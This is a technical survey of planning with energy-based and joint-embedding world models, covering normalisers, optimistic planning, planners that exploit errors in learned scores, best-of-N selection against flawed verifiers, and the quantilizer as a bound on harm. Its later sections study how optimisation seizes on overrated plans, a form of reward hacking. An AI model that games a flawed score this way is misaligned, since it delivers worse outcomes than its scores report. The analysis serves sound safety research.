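Suppose a courier's only choice is when to leave, and the energy is ((t − 30)/10)², with t in minutes after eight o'clock. Candidates at 10, 20, 40 and 60 minutes have energies of 4, 1, 1 and 9. The cross-entropy method, keeping the best two, 20 and 40, recentres on their mean, 30. Path-integral control gives the four candidates weights of 0.018, 0.368, 0.368 and 0.0001 and recentres on their weighted mean, 29.5. Gradient descent starting from 60, with a step size of 10, moves to 54 and needs many more steps to get close to 30.

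None of these searches produces samples from the distribution the energy defines. Dai and Du explain that one round of path-integral control estimates that distribution's mean, and that further rounds turn the method into an optimiser. If each refit were exact, ten rounds would have the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. A plan that outweighs a rival by a factor of 2.7 after one round would outweigh it by 22,000 after ten. The final plans therefore cluster around one good answer, so the share of them that end in a crash is not an estimate of the risk of crashing.

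### An early demonstration

In 2019, Du and colleagues applied path-integral control to a learned energy. They searched over states instead of actions to stop the planner from finding strange action sequences that exploit the model's errors. They compared their planner with one that used an ordinary next-state network.

When both models trained in advance on 100,000 random transitions, the difference was small. Scores closer to zero are better, and the energy model scored −5.14 at steering a particle across an open square, while the ordinary network scored −6.11. In a maze, the energy model scored −72 and the ordinary network −65. When the models had to learn while acting, the energy model scored −20 in the square and −163 in the maze, while the ordinary network scored −851 and −950.

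Much of this advantage seems to come from how the models learn rather than from the planning. In one test on the simulated seven-jointed arm, both models trained on the same recorded data, but in sequence and with every item repeated 100 times to imitate the repetitiveness of live experience. The energy model's score fell from −4,438 to −5,114, and the ordinary network's fell from −5,041 to −12,838.

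Planning over states did help when Du and colleagues added a large obstacle that neither model had seen, scoring −62 against −81. The arm's planner used the simulator's true rule for turning a pair of states into an action, and its score fell from −3,782 to −4,694 with a learned rule. PPO, a standard method that learns to act without a model, scored −9,300 with the same amount of experience and about −1,000 with 50 to 100 times more.

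### Energies on different scales

The planner of Du and colleagues scores a path by adding the energies of its steps, as if the path's probability were proportional to exp(−total energy). That holds only if the normaliser is the same at every state along the way. The correct formula divides each step's weight by the normaliser Z of the state it leaves:

$$p(s_2,\dots,s_T\mid s_1) = \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} \frac{\exp(-E(s_t,s_{t+1}))}{Z(s_t)}.$$

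Suppose each step of a two-step path has a weight of 20 out of a total of 200, so the path's probability is 1 percent. Each step of another two-step path has a weight of 5 out of 10, so that path's probability is 25 percent. The products of the raw weights are 400 and 25, so a search on energy alone picks the first path, which is 25 times less likely.

The courier's choice of route shows the same error in a single step. An on-time delivery has weight 90 on route A and 120 on route B, giving energies of −4.50 and −4.79. A planner looking for the lowest energy consistent with "delivered on time" therefore picks B. But the weights of all outcomes add up to Z = 100 on A and Z = 200 on B, so the parcel arrives on time with probability 0.90 on A and 0.60 on B. Adding log Z to each energy gives 0.11 for A and 0.51 for B, which correctly ranks A first. Choosing B also raises the risk of a crash from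 1 to 10 percent.

In some models, leaving out Z systematically favours unpredictable actions. Suppose the van arrives at nine o'clock on average by either route, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes on A and 20 on B, and the customer wants the parcel at 9:02. If the energy is the squared error divided by twice the variance, the unnormalised weight of a 9:02 arrival is 0.61 on A and 0.995 on B, so B scores better. But once each weight is divided by its route's Z, a 9:02 arrival is about six times as likely on A. If the routes were equally variable, they would have the same Z and the raw energies could be compared safely.

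### Planning for luck

A correct normaliser doesn't prevent the next error, which comes from treating planning as inference. In that approach, the planner looks for a distribution over trajectories that earns a high reward while staying close to a base distribution p₀, which combines the prior over actions with the true dynamics. Dai and Du give the solution as

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p_0(\tau)\exp(R(\tau)/\lambda)}{Z}.$$

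Suppose the courier can take a job that pays 1 for certain, or a job that pays 5 with probability 10 percent and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays 0.5 on average, so the certain job is better. With λ = 1, however, the formula weights each job by its average exponentiated reward. The weight is e, or about 2.7, for the certain job and 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰, or about 15.7, for the gamble. If the prior gives the jobs equal probability, the planner takes the gamble about 85 percent of the time.

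The formula's error is that it reweights outcomes as well as actions. Among trajectories that take the gamble, q* gives winning a probability of 94 percent, although the courier has no influence over the draw. The error grows as the temperature λ falls, and as λ approaches zero the planner ranks each job by its best possible outcome. Above a temperature of about 3.3, this planner would rank the certain job higher.

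Rare disasters barely affect such a plan. Let an on-time delivery be worth 1, a late one 0 and a crash −100. The true averages are −0.1 for route A and −9.4 for route B. At λ = 1, the optimistic planner instead compares the logarithms of the average exponentiated values, which are 0.93 and 0.66. A bonus of 0.3 for taking B would make it switch from A to B, but making the crash a thousand times worse would make almost no difference.

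The usual repair, which Sergey Levine set out in a 2018 tutorial on control as inference, is to hold the dynamics fixed. The planner may change the probabilities of its own actions but must leave the probabilities of outcomes alone. If V is the value of the next state and r the immediate reward, and one ignores discounting and sets λ = 1, the value of an action changes from

$$r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\exp V(s')] \quad \text{to} \quad r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

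The jobs' weights become e¹ = 2.7 and e^0.5 = 1.6, so the planner takes the certain job 62 percent of the time, and nearly always at low temperatures. The two formulas agree when the dynamics are deterministic, and Dai and Du note that most planners assume they are.

For a score-only model, the repair takes a lot of computation because it requires averaging over next states. Searching for the lowest-energy trajectory avoids the average but makes the original error in its most extreme form. The search picks the gamble, because winning it has an energy of −log 0.1 − 5 = −2.7, while the certain job has an energy of −1. A planner that searches directly over states chooses outcomes as well as actions, so its design makes it count on good luck when outcomes depend on chance. The same optimism affects sequence models that choose actions by conditioning on a high return. A model conditioned on a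 return of 5 will always gamble, because only the gamble ever returned 5.

### Scoring an average future

Many planners avoid searching over states by predicting a single outcome for each plan and measuring its distance from the goal. This fails when a plan can have several outcomes. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of those outcomes, which may never occur.

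Suppose a van has to reach a depot at kilometre 10. The first plan gets it there if a bridge is open, which happens half the time, and otherwise leaves it at kilometre 0. The second plan always stops at kilometre 7. The first plan's average position is kilometre 5, so the squared distance from that average to the depot is 25, compared with 9 for the second plan. A planner that minimises this distance chooses the second plan, even though it never reaches the depot.

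*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in joint-embedding world models, which turn each camera image into a list of numbers (a representation) and predict future representations instead of images. Planners built on such models, including the small library by Terver and colleagues, usually score a plan by the distance between the predicted representation and the goal's. Hu and colleagues replace that distance with a likelihood. Their model, S-JEPA, is trained to remove the noise from a noisy version of the true future, given the recent past and a sequence of actions.

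To score actions a against a goal g, the planner adds noise to the goal and measures how well the model restores it:

$$E(a\mid g) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon \left\| f(g_k, k \mid c, a) - g \right\|^2, \qquad g_k = \sqrt{\alpha_k}\,g + \sqrt{1-\alpha_k}\,\epsilon.$$

Here f is the model, c is the recent past, k is the noise level, w_k is the weight given to that level, α_k falls towards zero as noise increases, and ε is Gaussian noise. The model can restore the goal if the actions could lead to it. Otherwise, it restores some other future, and the energy is high.

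At the highest noise level the noisy goal carries no information, so the model can only return the average future. The energy is then the squared distance from the average to the goal, which makes the usual planner a special case. In the depot example, the energies at this level are 25 and 9, as before. Suppose instead that the noise has a standard deviation of 3 kilometres. Under the first plan the van ends at kilometre 0 or 10, and a noisy goal near 10 almost always comes from 10. An ideal denoiser therefore usually returns a value close to 10, and the energy drops to about 3.6. Under the second plan the van can only end at kilometre 7, so the energy stays at 9.

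Adding up the energies over all noise levels gives a bound on the goal's log-probability density:

$$-\log p(g\mid c,a) \le \frac{1}{2}\int_0^\infty E_\gamma(a\mid g)\,d\gamma + C,$$

where γ is the ratio of signal to noise and E_γ is the energy at that level. The constant C is the same for every action, so the missing normaliser causes no trouble. This may seem surprising, because a gradient learned at a single noise level leaves a free constant for each action. But at the highest noise level every action leads to the same known bell curve, and following the gradients down from there fixes the constant. For an ideal model in the depot example, the integral's half comes to 0.69 for the first plan, which is −log 0.5, and to infinity for the second.

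The bound is exact only for an exact model, and the planner approximates the integral using two noise levels and typically one noise draw at each. On the simulated robot tasks described below, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from 16 levels and four draws. Hu and colleagues made this comparison only on that benchmark.

S-JEPA can generate representations in ten denoising steps, so it is not strictly a score-only model. Its planner uses this ability to turn a written instruction into a goal. But the planner never samples the futures it scores, so it still shows how well scores alone can guide the choice of plan.

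### Two doors and a wall

Hu and colleagues tested the planner in a simulation where an agent has to get past a wall. The wall has two identical-looking doors, and a random one is open in each episode. The goal lies just beyond the wall, halfway between the doors. A plan that aims through a door ends either beyond the wall or against it, while a plan that heads straight for the goal always stops at the wall.

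The energy planner reached the goal in 86 percent of 50 trials. The same model succeeded in 42 percent when plans were scored by distance at the highest noise level, and DINO-WM, an earlier joint-embedding planner, succeeded in 38 percent. In 24 of its 31 failures, DINO-WM ended against the wall opposite the goal. Its score ranks that position closer to the goal than the average of the two possible outcomes of trying a door.

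The advantage depended on how uncertain the doors were. Hu and colleagues trained new models for four settings, with five training runs each.

| Probability that the upper door is the open one | Success with distance | Success with energy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.86 |

The two scores do equally well when the world is deterministic, as the theory predicts for plans with a single Gaussian future. When the door is wrong one time in ten, the distance score loses 14 points.

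They also drew 300 random action sequences for each trial and ran each one with either door open. The energy ranked a sequence that could reach the goal above one that could not 96 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the same model's distance score. About 6 percent of the sequences could reach the goal, and each of those worked with only one of the doors open. This test therefore measures how well the energy separates possible plans from impossible ones, but not whether it ranks a plan with a 90 percent chance of success above one with a 50 percent chance.

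### Robots, and goals beyond the horizon

In the CALVIN benchmark, a simulated robot arm pushes blocks, opens drawers and moves objects around a table. Given a picture of the goal, the energy planner completed 46 percent of 1,011 tasks, while a distance-based planner with the same architecture, data and training budget completed 27 percent. S-JEPA scored by distance completed 32 percent, so most of the 19-point improvement came from the lower noise levels. The energy planner's lead over S-JEPA scored by distance was 22 percentage points in the third of tasks where the model's sampled futures varied most, and 4 points in the third where they varied least.

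Training the models to predict 2 seconds ahead instead of half a second raised the success rate to 57 percent with the energy score and 31 percent with the distance score. With a written instruction as the goal, the energy planner reached 63 percent. Hu and colleagues compare this 63 percent with the 31 percent, but the two results differ in the type of goal as well as the score. Replaying the recorded human actions at the planner's speed succeeds only 68 percent of the time, so the benchmark leaves less room for improvement than the percentages suggest.

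On a real arm, the energy planner completed 85 of 100 trials from a goal image and 94 from a typed instruction. The distance planner completed 60 from a goal image. The person who judged success from video did not know which planner had run. In ten trials where the object in the goal image was missing from the table, the energy of every candidate plan stayed high and the arm did not move.

A planner can also combine goals by adding their energies, which amounts to requiring all of them. That is wrong when the goals are alternatives. When Hu and colleagues sampled four possible goals for each instruction and added their energies, success fell from 52 to 47 percent, because at high noise the sum favours the average of the four goals. Taking a soft minimum of the energies, which requires only one of the goals, raised success to 55 percent.

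How useful a denoiser's energy is also depends on how the denoiser was trained. At low noise the model can copy the noisy future and ignore the actions, so Hu and colleagues train S-JEPA to predict the clean future and draw half the noise levels from near the top of the range. On a block-pushing task, the resulting energies correlated at 0.95 with the true distance between outcome and goal. With the more common method of predicting the noise at uniformly chosen levels, the correlation was between 0.06 and 0.25.

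The energy becomes uninformative for goals further away than the model was trained to predict. To measure this, Hu and colleagues replaced the first action of a human demonstration with each point on a grid of alternatives and counted the share that had lower energy than the original. A share near 0 means that the energy ranks the demonstrated action above nearly all alternatives, and 0.5 is chance. For the model trained to predict up to half a second ahead, the share was 0.004 for goals half a second away, 0.41 at one second and 0.53 at two. For the model trained to predict up to two seconds ahead, it stayed at or below 0.017 throughout. On the real arm, with the goal two seconds away, the short-range model completed 3 of 10 trials and the longer-range one completed 9 of 10.

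When the goal is beyond the planner's range, the planner still returns a lowest-energy plan, but the ranking reflects how predictable each plan's outcome is, not whether the plan leads to the goal. Lower energy than the other candidates is therefore not evidence that the goal is within range.

The energy is also quick to compute, because scoring a distant goal takes one prediction instead of a simulated journey. Hu and colleagues extracted it from an existing navigation model without retraining. Planning with it nearly matched the official planner's average error (1.12 against 1.107) and took 4.5 seconds per route instead of 188. More rounds of search increased the error, because the search found low energies in places the model had never been trained on.

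Even a perfect goal likelihood leaves out the outcomes that miss the goal. Suppose a third route has a 91 percent chance of delivering on time and a 9 percent chance of crashing, while route A's chances are 90 and 1 percent. The third route ranks higher if the planner considers only on-time delivery. To weigh delays against crashes, the planner needs an average over all the outcomes.

### Averages without samples

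Spectral representations offer a way to get such averages from an energy-based model without sampling from it. On the values used earlier (1 for on time, 0 for late and −100 for a crash), route A's average is

$$0.9\times 1 + 0.09\times 0 + 0.01\times(-100) = -0.1.$$

This is the inner product of a list of probabilities, which depends on the route, and a list of values, which is the same for every route. Changing the value of a crash changes only the list of values.

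Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with experiments, extend this to large state spaces. They write the transition probability as an inner product of features, P(s′|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μ(s′)⟩, and assume that the reward is also linear in φ, with weights θ. Let Q be the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following a fixed policy, with future rewards discounted by γ per step. If V(s′) is the value of the next state, then

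$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\int P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\,ds' = \Big\langle \phi(s,a),\; \theta + \gamma\int \mu(s')V(s')\,ds' \Big\rangle.$$

The value of every policy is therefore linear in the same features. Such features always exist, but they may be infinitely many.

An energy-based model does not come in this form, because its inner product sits inside an exponential. Let the energy be −ψ(s,a)·ν(s′), where ψ and ν are learned networks that output vectors. The conversion starts by completing the square:

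$$\exp(\psi\cdot\nu) = \exp\left(\tfrac12\|\psi\|^2\right)\exp\left(\tfrac12\|\nu\|^2\right)\exp\left(-\tfrac12\|\psi-\nu\|^2\right).$$

The last factor depends only on the difference between the two vectors. It equals the average of cos(ω·(ψ − ν)) over random vectors ω drawn from a standard Gaussian. Since cos(x − y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y, this average separates into a part for ψ and a part for ν. With N random draws,

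$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12\|\psi-\nu\|^2\right) \approx \zeta(\psi)\cdot\zeta(\nu),$$

$$\zeta(x) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\big(\cos\omega_1\!\cdot x,\ \sin\omega_1\!\cdot x,\ \dots,\ \cos\omega_N\!\cdot x,\ \sin\omega_N\!\cdot x\big).$$

These are random Fourier features. The normaliser is the integral of all the weights over s′, so it is linear in the same features:

$$Z(s,a) \approx \exp\left(\tfrac12\|\psi\|^2\right)\,\zeta(\psi)\cdot u, \qquad u = \int \exp\left(\tfrac12\|\nu(s')\|^2\right)\zeta(\nu(s'))\,ds'.$$

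When one divides the weight by Z, the factor containing ‖ψ‖² cancels, and what remains is

$$\phi(s,a) = \frac{\zeta(\psi(s,a))}{\zeta(\psi(s,a))\cdot u}.$$

The vector u is still an integral over every possible next state, which is hard to compute. But the whole model needs only one such vector, instead of a separate normaliser for each state and action, and a network can learn its effect from data. The weights that turn features into values contain a similar integral, and training fits them to recorded transitions and rewards. These averages use samples from the world, so the model doesn't have to generate any. Holding the dynamics fixed keeps the planner from counting on lucky outcomes, and averaging the values of outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves keeps it from scoring an average future.

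Random features estimate the probability of rare harms poorly because they have an additive error of roughly 1/√N, which is about 0.03 for a thousand draws. If ψ and ν are 5 units apart, the true value of the last factor is 0.000004, so the error is far larger than the value and the estimated probability can be negative. Learning the weights from records doesn't help with a crash that never appears in them.

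In *Diffusion Spectral Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, Shribak, Gao and colleagues (2024) learn ψ by denoising and then replace the random features with a small trained network that uses sine functions. The derivation guides the network's design, but the linear formula does not hold exactly. After 200,000 steps on a simulated running robot, their method scored 7,224, compared with 2,564 for PolyGRAD, which plans by sampling from a diffusion model. Their method also ran about four times faster. On a simulated humanoid, it scored 821, below PolyGRAD at 1,027 and SAC, a standard method without a model, at 1,794.

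Gao and colleagues compared four kinds of spectral representation on 27 simulated control tasks, with five runs each. The two energy-based kinds did best. Their improvement over TD3, the model-free method they were built on, was largest in the hardest tasks, such as controlling a dog-like robot from 223 measurements of its body. On eight tasks with camera images, they performed about as well as leading model-based methods and took much less time to train.

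The survey also gives a theorem that guarantees a nearly optimal policy after a number of episodes polynomial in the relevant quantities. The theorem assumes that the true features belong to a finite set of candidates, that the features have bounded size, and that the eigenvalues of the associated kernel (a measure of how many features matter) fall to zero fast enough. It also requires an exploration bonus. Its bound grows with the number of available actions, but the experiments use continuous actions, of which there are infinitely many.

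In theory, features learned from the dynamics alone can express every policy's value. In the experiments, performance improved on every task tested when the features were also trained on errors in the predicted values. Gao and colleagues attribute this to useful features being lost when the infinite list of features is cut short. The learned weights are also specific to one policy and one reward, so a spectral method has to learn new weights for a new destination before its averages apply, while a search-based planner can add an energy term.

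## Keeping the planner from exploiting errors in the scores

A planner that searches for the best score tends to choose a plan that is worse than its score suggests, because a good score comes partly from merit and partly from error. Suppose a courier's model estimates the travel times of 1,000 routes that all really take 30 minutes, and its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The lowest estimate will be about 23.5 minutes. With a million such routes, it will be about 20 minutes, but the drive will still take 30.

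Errors are usually largest for unfamiliar plans, which makes the planner more likely to pick them. If 990 of the routes have errors of about 1 minute and ten little-used ones have errors of about 10 minutes, one of those ten will look fastest about 99 percent of the time. A model can therefore score nearly every plan accurately and still be badly wrong about the one the planner picks.

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives an example from Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block into place. The learned model scored an expert's recorded actions at 4.75, where lower is better. The cross-entropy method found actions that scored 4.40, but its plan moved steadily away from the expert's, and its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest. This is one trace chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such drift happens.

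### Why scores alone give little warning

A score-only model can't draw a few hundred ordinary outcomes to compare with the planner's choice, as a generator can. Without that comparison, the lowest-energy outcome can be misleading even when every score is right. Suppose each of 100 streets is independently blocked one morning in ten, and let the energy be the negative log-probability. The lowest-energy morning has no blocked streets and an energy of 10.5, but it happens only about once in 38,000 mornings. An ordinary morning has about ten blocked streets and an energy of 32.5, give or take 6.6. Samples would show that a plan relying on the all-clear morning depends on a very rare event, but a planner with only scores would favor that morning because it has the lowest energy.

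Searching harder doesn't supply the missing comparison. Beckham and Pal (2023), in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*, point out that the modes a gradient search returns may vary little, so they can all share the same error. Scoring recorded outcomes and checking whether the chosen outcome's score falls within their range is a partial substitute. This works for familiar routes, but there are no records for a route nobody has driven, where the errors are likely to be largest.

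### Training the model against the search

Some searches exploit a model more than others. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measure exploitation by the gap

$$\Delta = L_{\text{env}} - L_{\text{model}},$$

where L_model is the distance to the goal that the model predicts for a plan and L_env is the distance that results when a simulator carries the plan out. On 50 new maze problems, the gap grew steadily as gradient descent improved its plans. The cross-entropy method had almost no gap. This fits a broader comparison by Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, who tried four searches and found the cross-entropy method best for both simulated navigation and real manipulation. The Push-T trace shows that the cross-entropy method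 can exploit a model too.

An obvious repair is to train the model on the plans that fooled it. Agrawal and colleagues ran gradient descent, carried out its plans in the simulator, added the true results to the training data and repeated. They also tried adversarial training, which needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it looks for the small change to the state z and action a that most increases the model's error, then trains the model f to predict the recorded next state z′ anyway:

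$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a} \left\| f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\ a+\delta_a) - z' \right\|^2\right].$$

The changes δ stay within fixed limits, and a single gradient step is enough to find them. The table gives success rates in percent. Agrawal and colleagues did not test retraining on Reacher, an arm-control task.

| Task | Gradient descent, original model | After retraining on its own plans | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method |
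|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

Retraining on the planner's own plans helped only in the maze and did not shrink the gap. Adversarial training shrank it, and gradient descent then matched or beat the cross-entropy method on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the cause is more a jagged cost surface with many false minima than a lack of data, and that adversarial training smooths this surface.

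Smoothing can reduce safety. Training treats the recorded outcome as correct even though the action has changed, so the model learns that small changes hardly matter, even near a kerb or a cliff edge, where they matter a great deal. Agrawal and colleagues found that performance fell when they allowed the changes to be too large, but they measured success at reaching goals, which would not show whether the model had become worse at predicting rare accidents.

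### Penalising unfamiliar plans

Another approach leaves the model as it is and charges the planner for straying from the data. An early version comes from Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*. An ordinary network predicts the next states, and an energy-based model trained on the same records scores how familiar each step is. The planner then maximises

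$$\sum_t \left[\, r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha E(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\right],$$

where r is the reward and α sets the size of the penalty. This energy covers the state, action and next state jointly, so it has a single normaliser. That adds the same constant to every plan of a given length and cannot change their order.

Suppose the model predicts that a familiar route will take 30 minutes and a shortcut through a disused freight yard will take 20. The familiar route has an energy of 3 and the shortcut has an energy of 40. With a penalty of 0.1 minutes per unit of energy, the totals are 30.3 and 24, so the planner takes the shortcut. With a penalty of 0.5, the totals are 31.5 and 40, so the planner takes the familiar route. The planner's choice changes at a penalty of about 0.27, but nothing in the model shows that this is the right value. Boney and colleagues found that results were sensitive to the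 penalty weight α and used values from 0.001 to 0.05 on different tasks.

On Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the penalty raised the average return of an existing planner from 10,955 to 13,052. Both averages had a spread of about 2,800 either way, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The penalty did not improve results on three tasks with few action dimensions. When the planner learned from scratch, the penalty helped most early on, and a simulated four-legged robot was walking reasonably well after 3.3 minutes of experience. Other methods overtook it on Half-cheetah later in training, which Boney and colleagues attribute to poor exploration. A penalty on unfamiliar steps discourages the planner from trying the things it needs to learn about.

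Boney and colleagues considered planning by sampling from the energy model but rejected it because it would take too much computation at every step. They use the energy as a penalty instead. This requires much less of the model, since a penalty only has to distinguish familiar steps from unfamiliar ones and doesn't need to give each mode the right share of probability.

Another approach is to make the scorer itself cautious. Brandon Trabucco and colleagues introduced conservative objective models in 2021. These models learn to predict a design's quality, but training also lowers the scores of designs found by gradient search and raises the scores of designs in the data. Beckham and Pal show that this amounts to training an energy-based model with short sampling walks, in which one network has to represent both how good a design is and how plausible it is. On a toy problem where valid points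 lay on a spiral and quality peaked at its empty centre, they struggled to find a setting that produced points both valid and good, but succeeded when they used separate networks for quality and plausibility.

A separate energy is also a learned score with its own errors, and the planner now searches for plans that do well on both scores. The energy protects against exploitation to the extent that few plans benefit from errors in both networks at once.

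### Checking that two goal measures agree

Pham and Bera use this idea in a planner called LEAP, short for Latent Energy Action Planning. It works with a joint-embedding world model, which it leaves unchanged. A small extra network, the decoder, translates a predicted representation into physical quantities such as positions. LEAP then minimises

$$E_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{latent}} + 10\,E_{\text{terminal}},$$

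where C_latent is the squared distance between the final predicted representation and the goal's, and E_terminal is the average squared difference between the decoded quantities and the goal's over the last two predicted steps. Neither term can be negative, so a low total requires both to be low.

Over four simulated tasks with 100 trials each, LEAP succeeded 94.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.5 percent for the cross-entropy method on the same world model. Most of the gain came from the task of moving a cube, where the success rate rose from 62 to 100 percent. On Push-T, it rose only from 88 to 90 percent. Planning took 1.28 seconds per trial with LEAP and 1.20 seconds with the cross-entropy method.

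That comparison is between whole planning systems. Besides adding the agreement check, LEAP replaces the cross-entropy method with a gradient-based search that starts from a guess by a network trained on expert actions. In a separate test with 50 trials per task, Pham and Bera removed only the agreement check, and success fell from 96.5 to 91.0 percent, or by 11 trials in 200. The cross-entropy method scored 77 percent in a 50-trial test, so most of the improvement seems to come from the other changes. The 5.5-point drop may also overstate the check's benefit, because Pham and Bera chose its weight of 10 using 50-trial tests of this kind. With weights of 1 and 3, success was lower than without the check.

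The two measures can share an error because the decoder reads the same predicted representation that the first term uses. If the model wrongly predicts that a van can drive through a wall, both the representation and the decoded position will show the van at its goal. The check does catch plans whose representation resembles the goal's but whose decoded position is wrong. Pham and Bera state that agreement between the measures does not guarantee that a plan stays close to the data. The method also needs a numerical description of the goal, which a robot outside a laboratory may not have.

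### Best-of-N selection

When the score comes from a verifier and a generator can draft answers, the usual method is best-of-N, which draws N drafts, grades each one and returns the one with the highest grade. It is common with language models because it needs no training. N also limits how far the result can move from the generator's ordinary behaviour.

To see how far, rank all possible drafts by grade and let u be the fraction that a draft beats. For a single random draft, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is Nu^{N−1}. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-ratio between the new probabilities and the old, is then

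$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

because the average of log u for the best of N is −1/N. Ties between grades can only reduce the divergence, so this is an upper bound. It equals 3.6 nats (units of natural logarithm) at N = 100 and grows slowly after that.

A small divergence doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose the true quality of draft delivery schedules is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the verifier grades them all correctly except for one in 1,000. That draft is worthless, but it has a shift running past midnight, which the verifier miscounts, so it gets a grade just above 1. Best-of-N returns a worthless schedule whenever the N drafts include one, so the average true quality is 0.999^N × N/(N + 1).

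| N | Bound on divergence (nats) | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 2.5 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.00 |

The grade of the chosen schedule rises with every row of the table, so the grades don't show that quality peaked at 31 drafts. Testing the verifier on random drafts would also make it look reliable, since it grades 99.9 percent of them correctly.

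Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse when this happens. Let ε² be the verifier's mean squared error on the generator's drafts. Let C measure how badly the generator covers the good answers, so that C is 50 if the aim is to match the good drafts and one draft in 50 is good. With quality between 0 and 1, the shortfall from the ideal is at most a constant times

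$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

once N is large enough. The first term falls as more drafts make it likelier that a good one is among them. The second rises because more drafts also bring in more of the rare answers that the verifier overrates.

No method can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of √(Cε²), which is proportional to ε. Best-of-N, even with the best choice of N, can only guarantee a shortfall proportional to ε^{2/3}. Ignoring constants, when ε is 0.01 the guaranteed shortfall is 0.01 for an ideal method and 0.046 for best-of-N. If coverage is uniform, meaning that no answer is vastly more probable under the ideal behaviour than under the generator, best-of-N matches the ideal method up to a logarithmic factor, but only if one knows roughly which N to use. These results apply to scoring finished answers. When a verifier grades partial answers, its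 errors can also accumulate along the sequence.

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative in which the level of caution doesn't depend on the amount of computation. It gives a draft with grade r a weight of max(r − λ, 0)/β, where the threshold λ is set so that the weights average 1, and β controls the caution. It then accepts each draft with probability proportional to its weight. Because the weight grows only linearly with the grade, an overrated draft gains a limited advantage, and the guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of drafts N grows.

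Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N and the cautious method on school mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 drafts per question from a small language model, Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four graders, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent compared with single drafts, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest grader, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the cautious method by 12.4 percent. Many of the differences across tasks and graders were too small to be statistically clear, and Huang and colleagues chose the best β for the cautious method. They suspect that best-of-N does better on tasks whose answers are simply right or wrong, because coverage is uniform on those tasks.

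### Sampling in place of maximising

A maximiser picks an overrated plan whenever it finds one, whereas a sampler picks it only in proportion to its weight, so a rare error stays fairly rare. If each schedule graded by the same flawed verifier gets a weight of exp(grade/0.2), as in Dai and Du's target distribution for verifiers, exact samples would be worthless about 0.5 percent of the time. Their average quality would be 0.80, however many drafts it took to obtain them. That is below the 0.94 of best-of-31 but well above the 0.37 of best-of-1,000.

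Exponential weights protect only against modest errors. If the midnight schedules, which are one in 1,000 drafts, got a grade of 3, they would make up 99 percent of the samples. To withstand errors of any size, a method has to limit how much it can raise a plan's probability, whatever the plan's grade.

### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such a method, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as the routes that human couriers take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction q of γ's probability, and samples one of them in proportion to γ. With q = 1 it imitates the couriers, and as q approaches zero it approaches picking the route with the highest expected utility among those they might take.

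The bound on harm takes two steps. Actions in the top slice become 1/q times as probable as before and all others drop to zero, so the new probability Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. (An action on the boundary gets only part of the increase.) Now let c(a) be the harm from action a, which may be unknown but is never negative. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

If human couriers cause a crash on 0.001 of their journeys and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's crash risk is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. It reaches 0.1 only if every dangerous route ranks in the top 1 percent. If danger is unrelated to rank, the risk stays at 0.001.

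The derivation does not depend on the ranking being right, so the bound holds however wrong the scores are. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer choosing among the delivery schedules returns a worthless one 1 percent of the time and has an average quality of 0.94, whether the faulty grade is just above 1 or as high as a million. With q = 0.001, every schedule in the top slice is worthless.

Best-of-N on trusted drafts has a similar guarantee, since it makes no draft more than N times as probable as it would be in a single random draw. If 0.1 percent of drafts are harmful, the best of 100 is harmful at most 9.5 percent of the time. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, the quantilizer is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. When neither method can make a draft more than 100 times as probable, the quantilizer's choice scores higher than 99.5 percent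 of drafts on average, compared with 99.0 percent for best-of-100.

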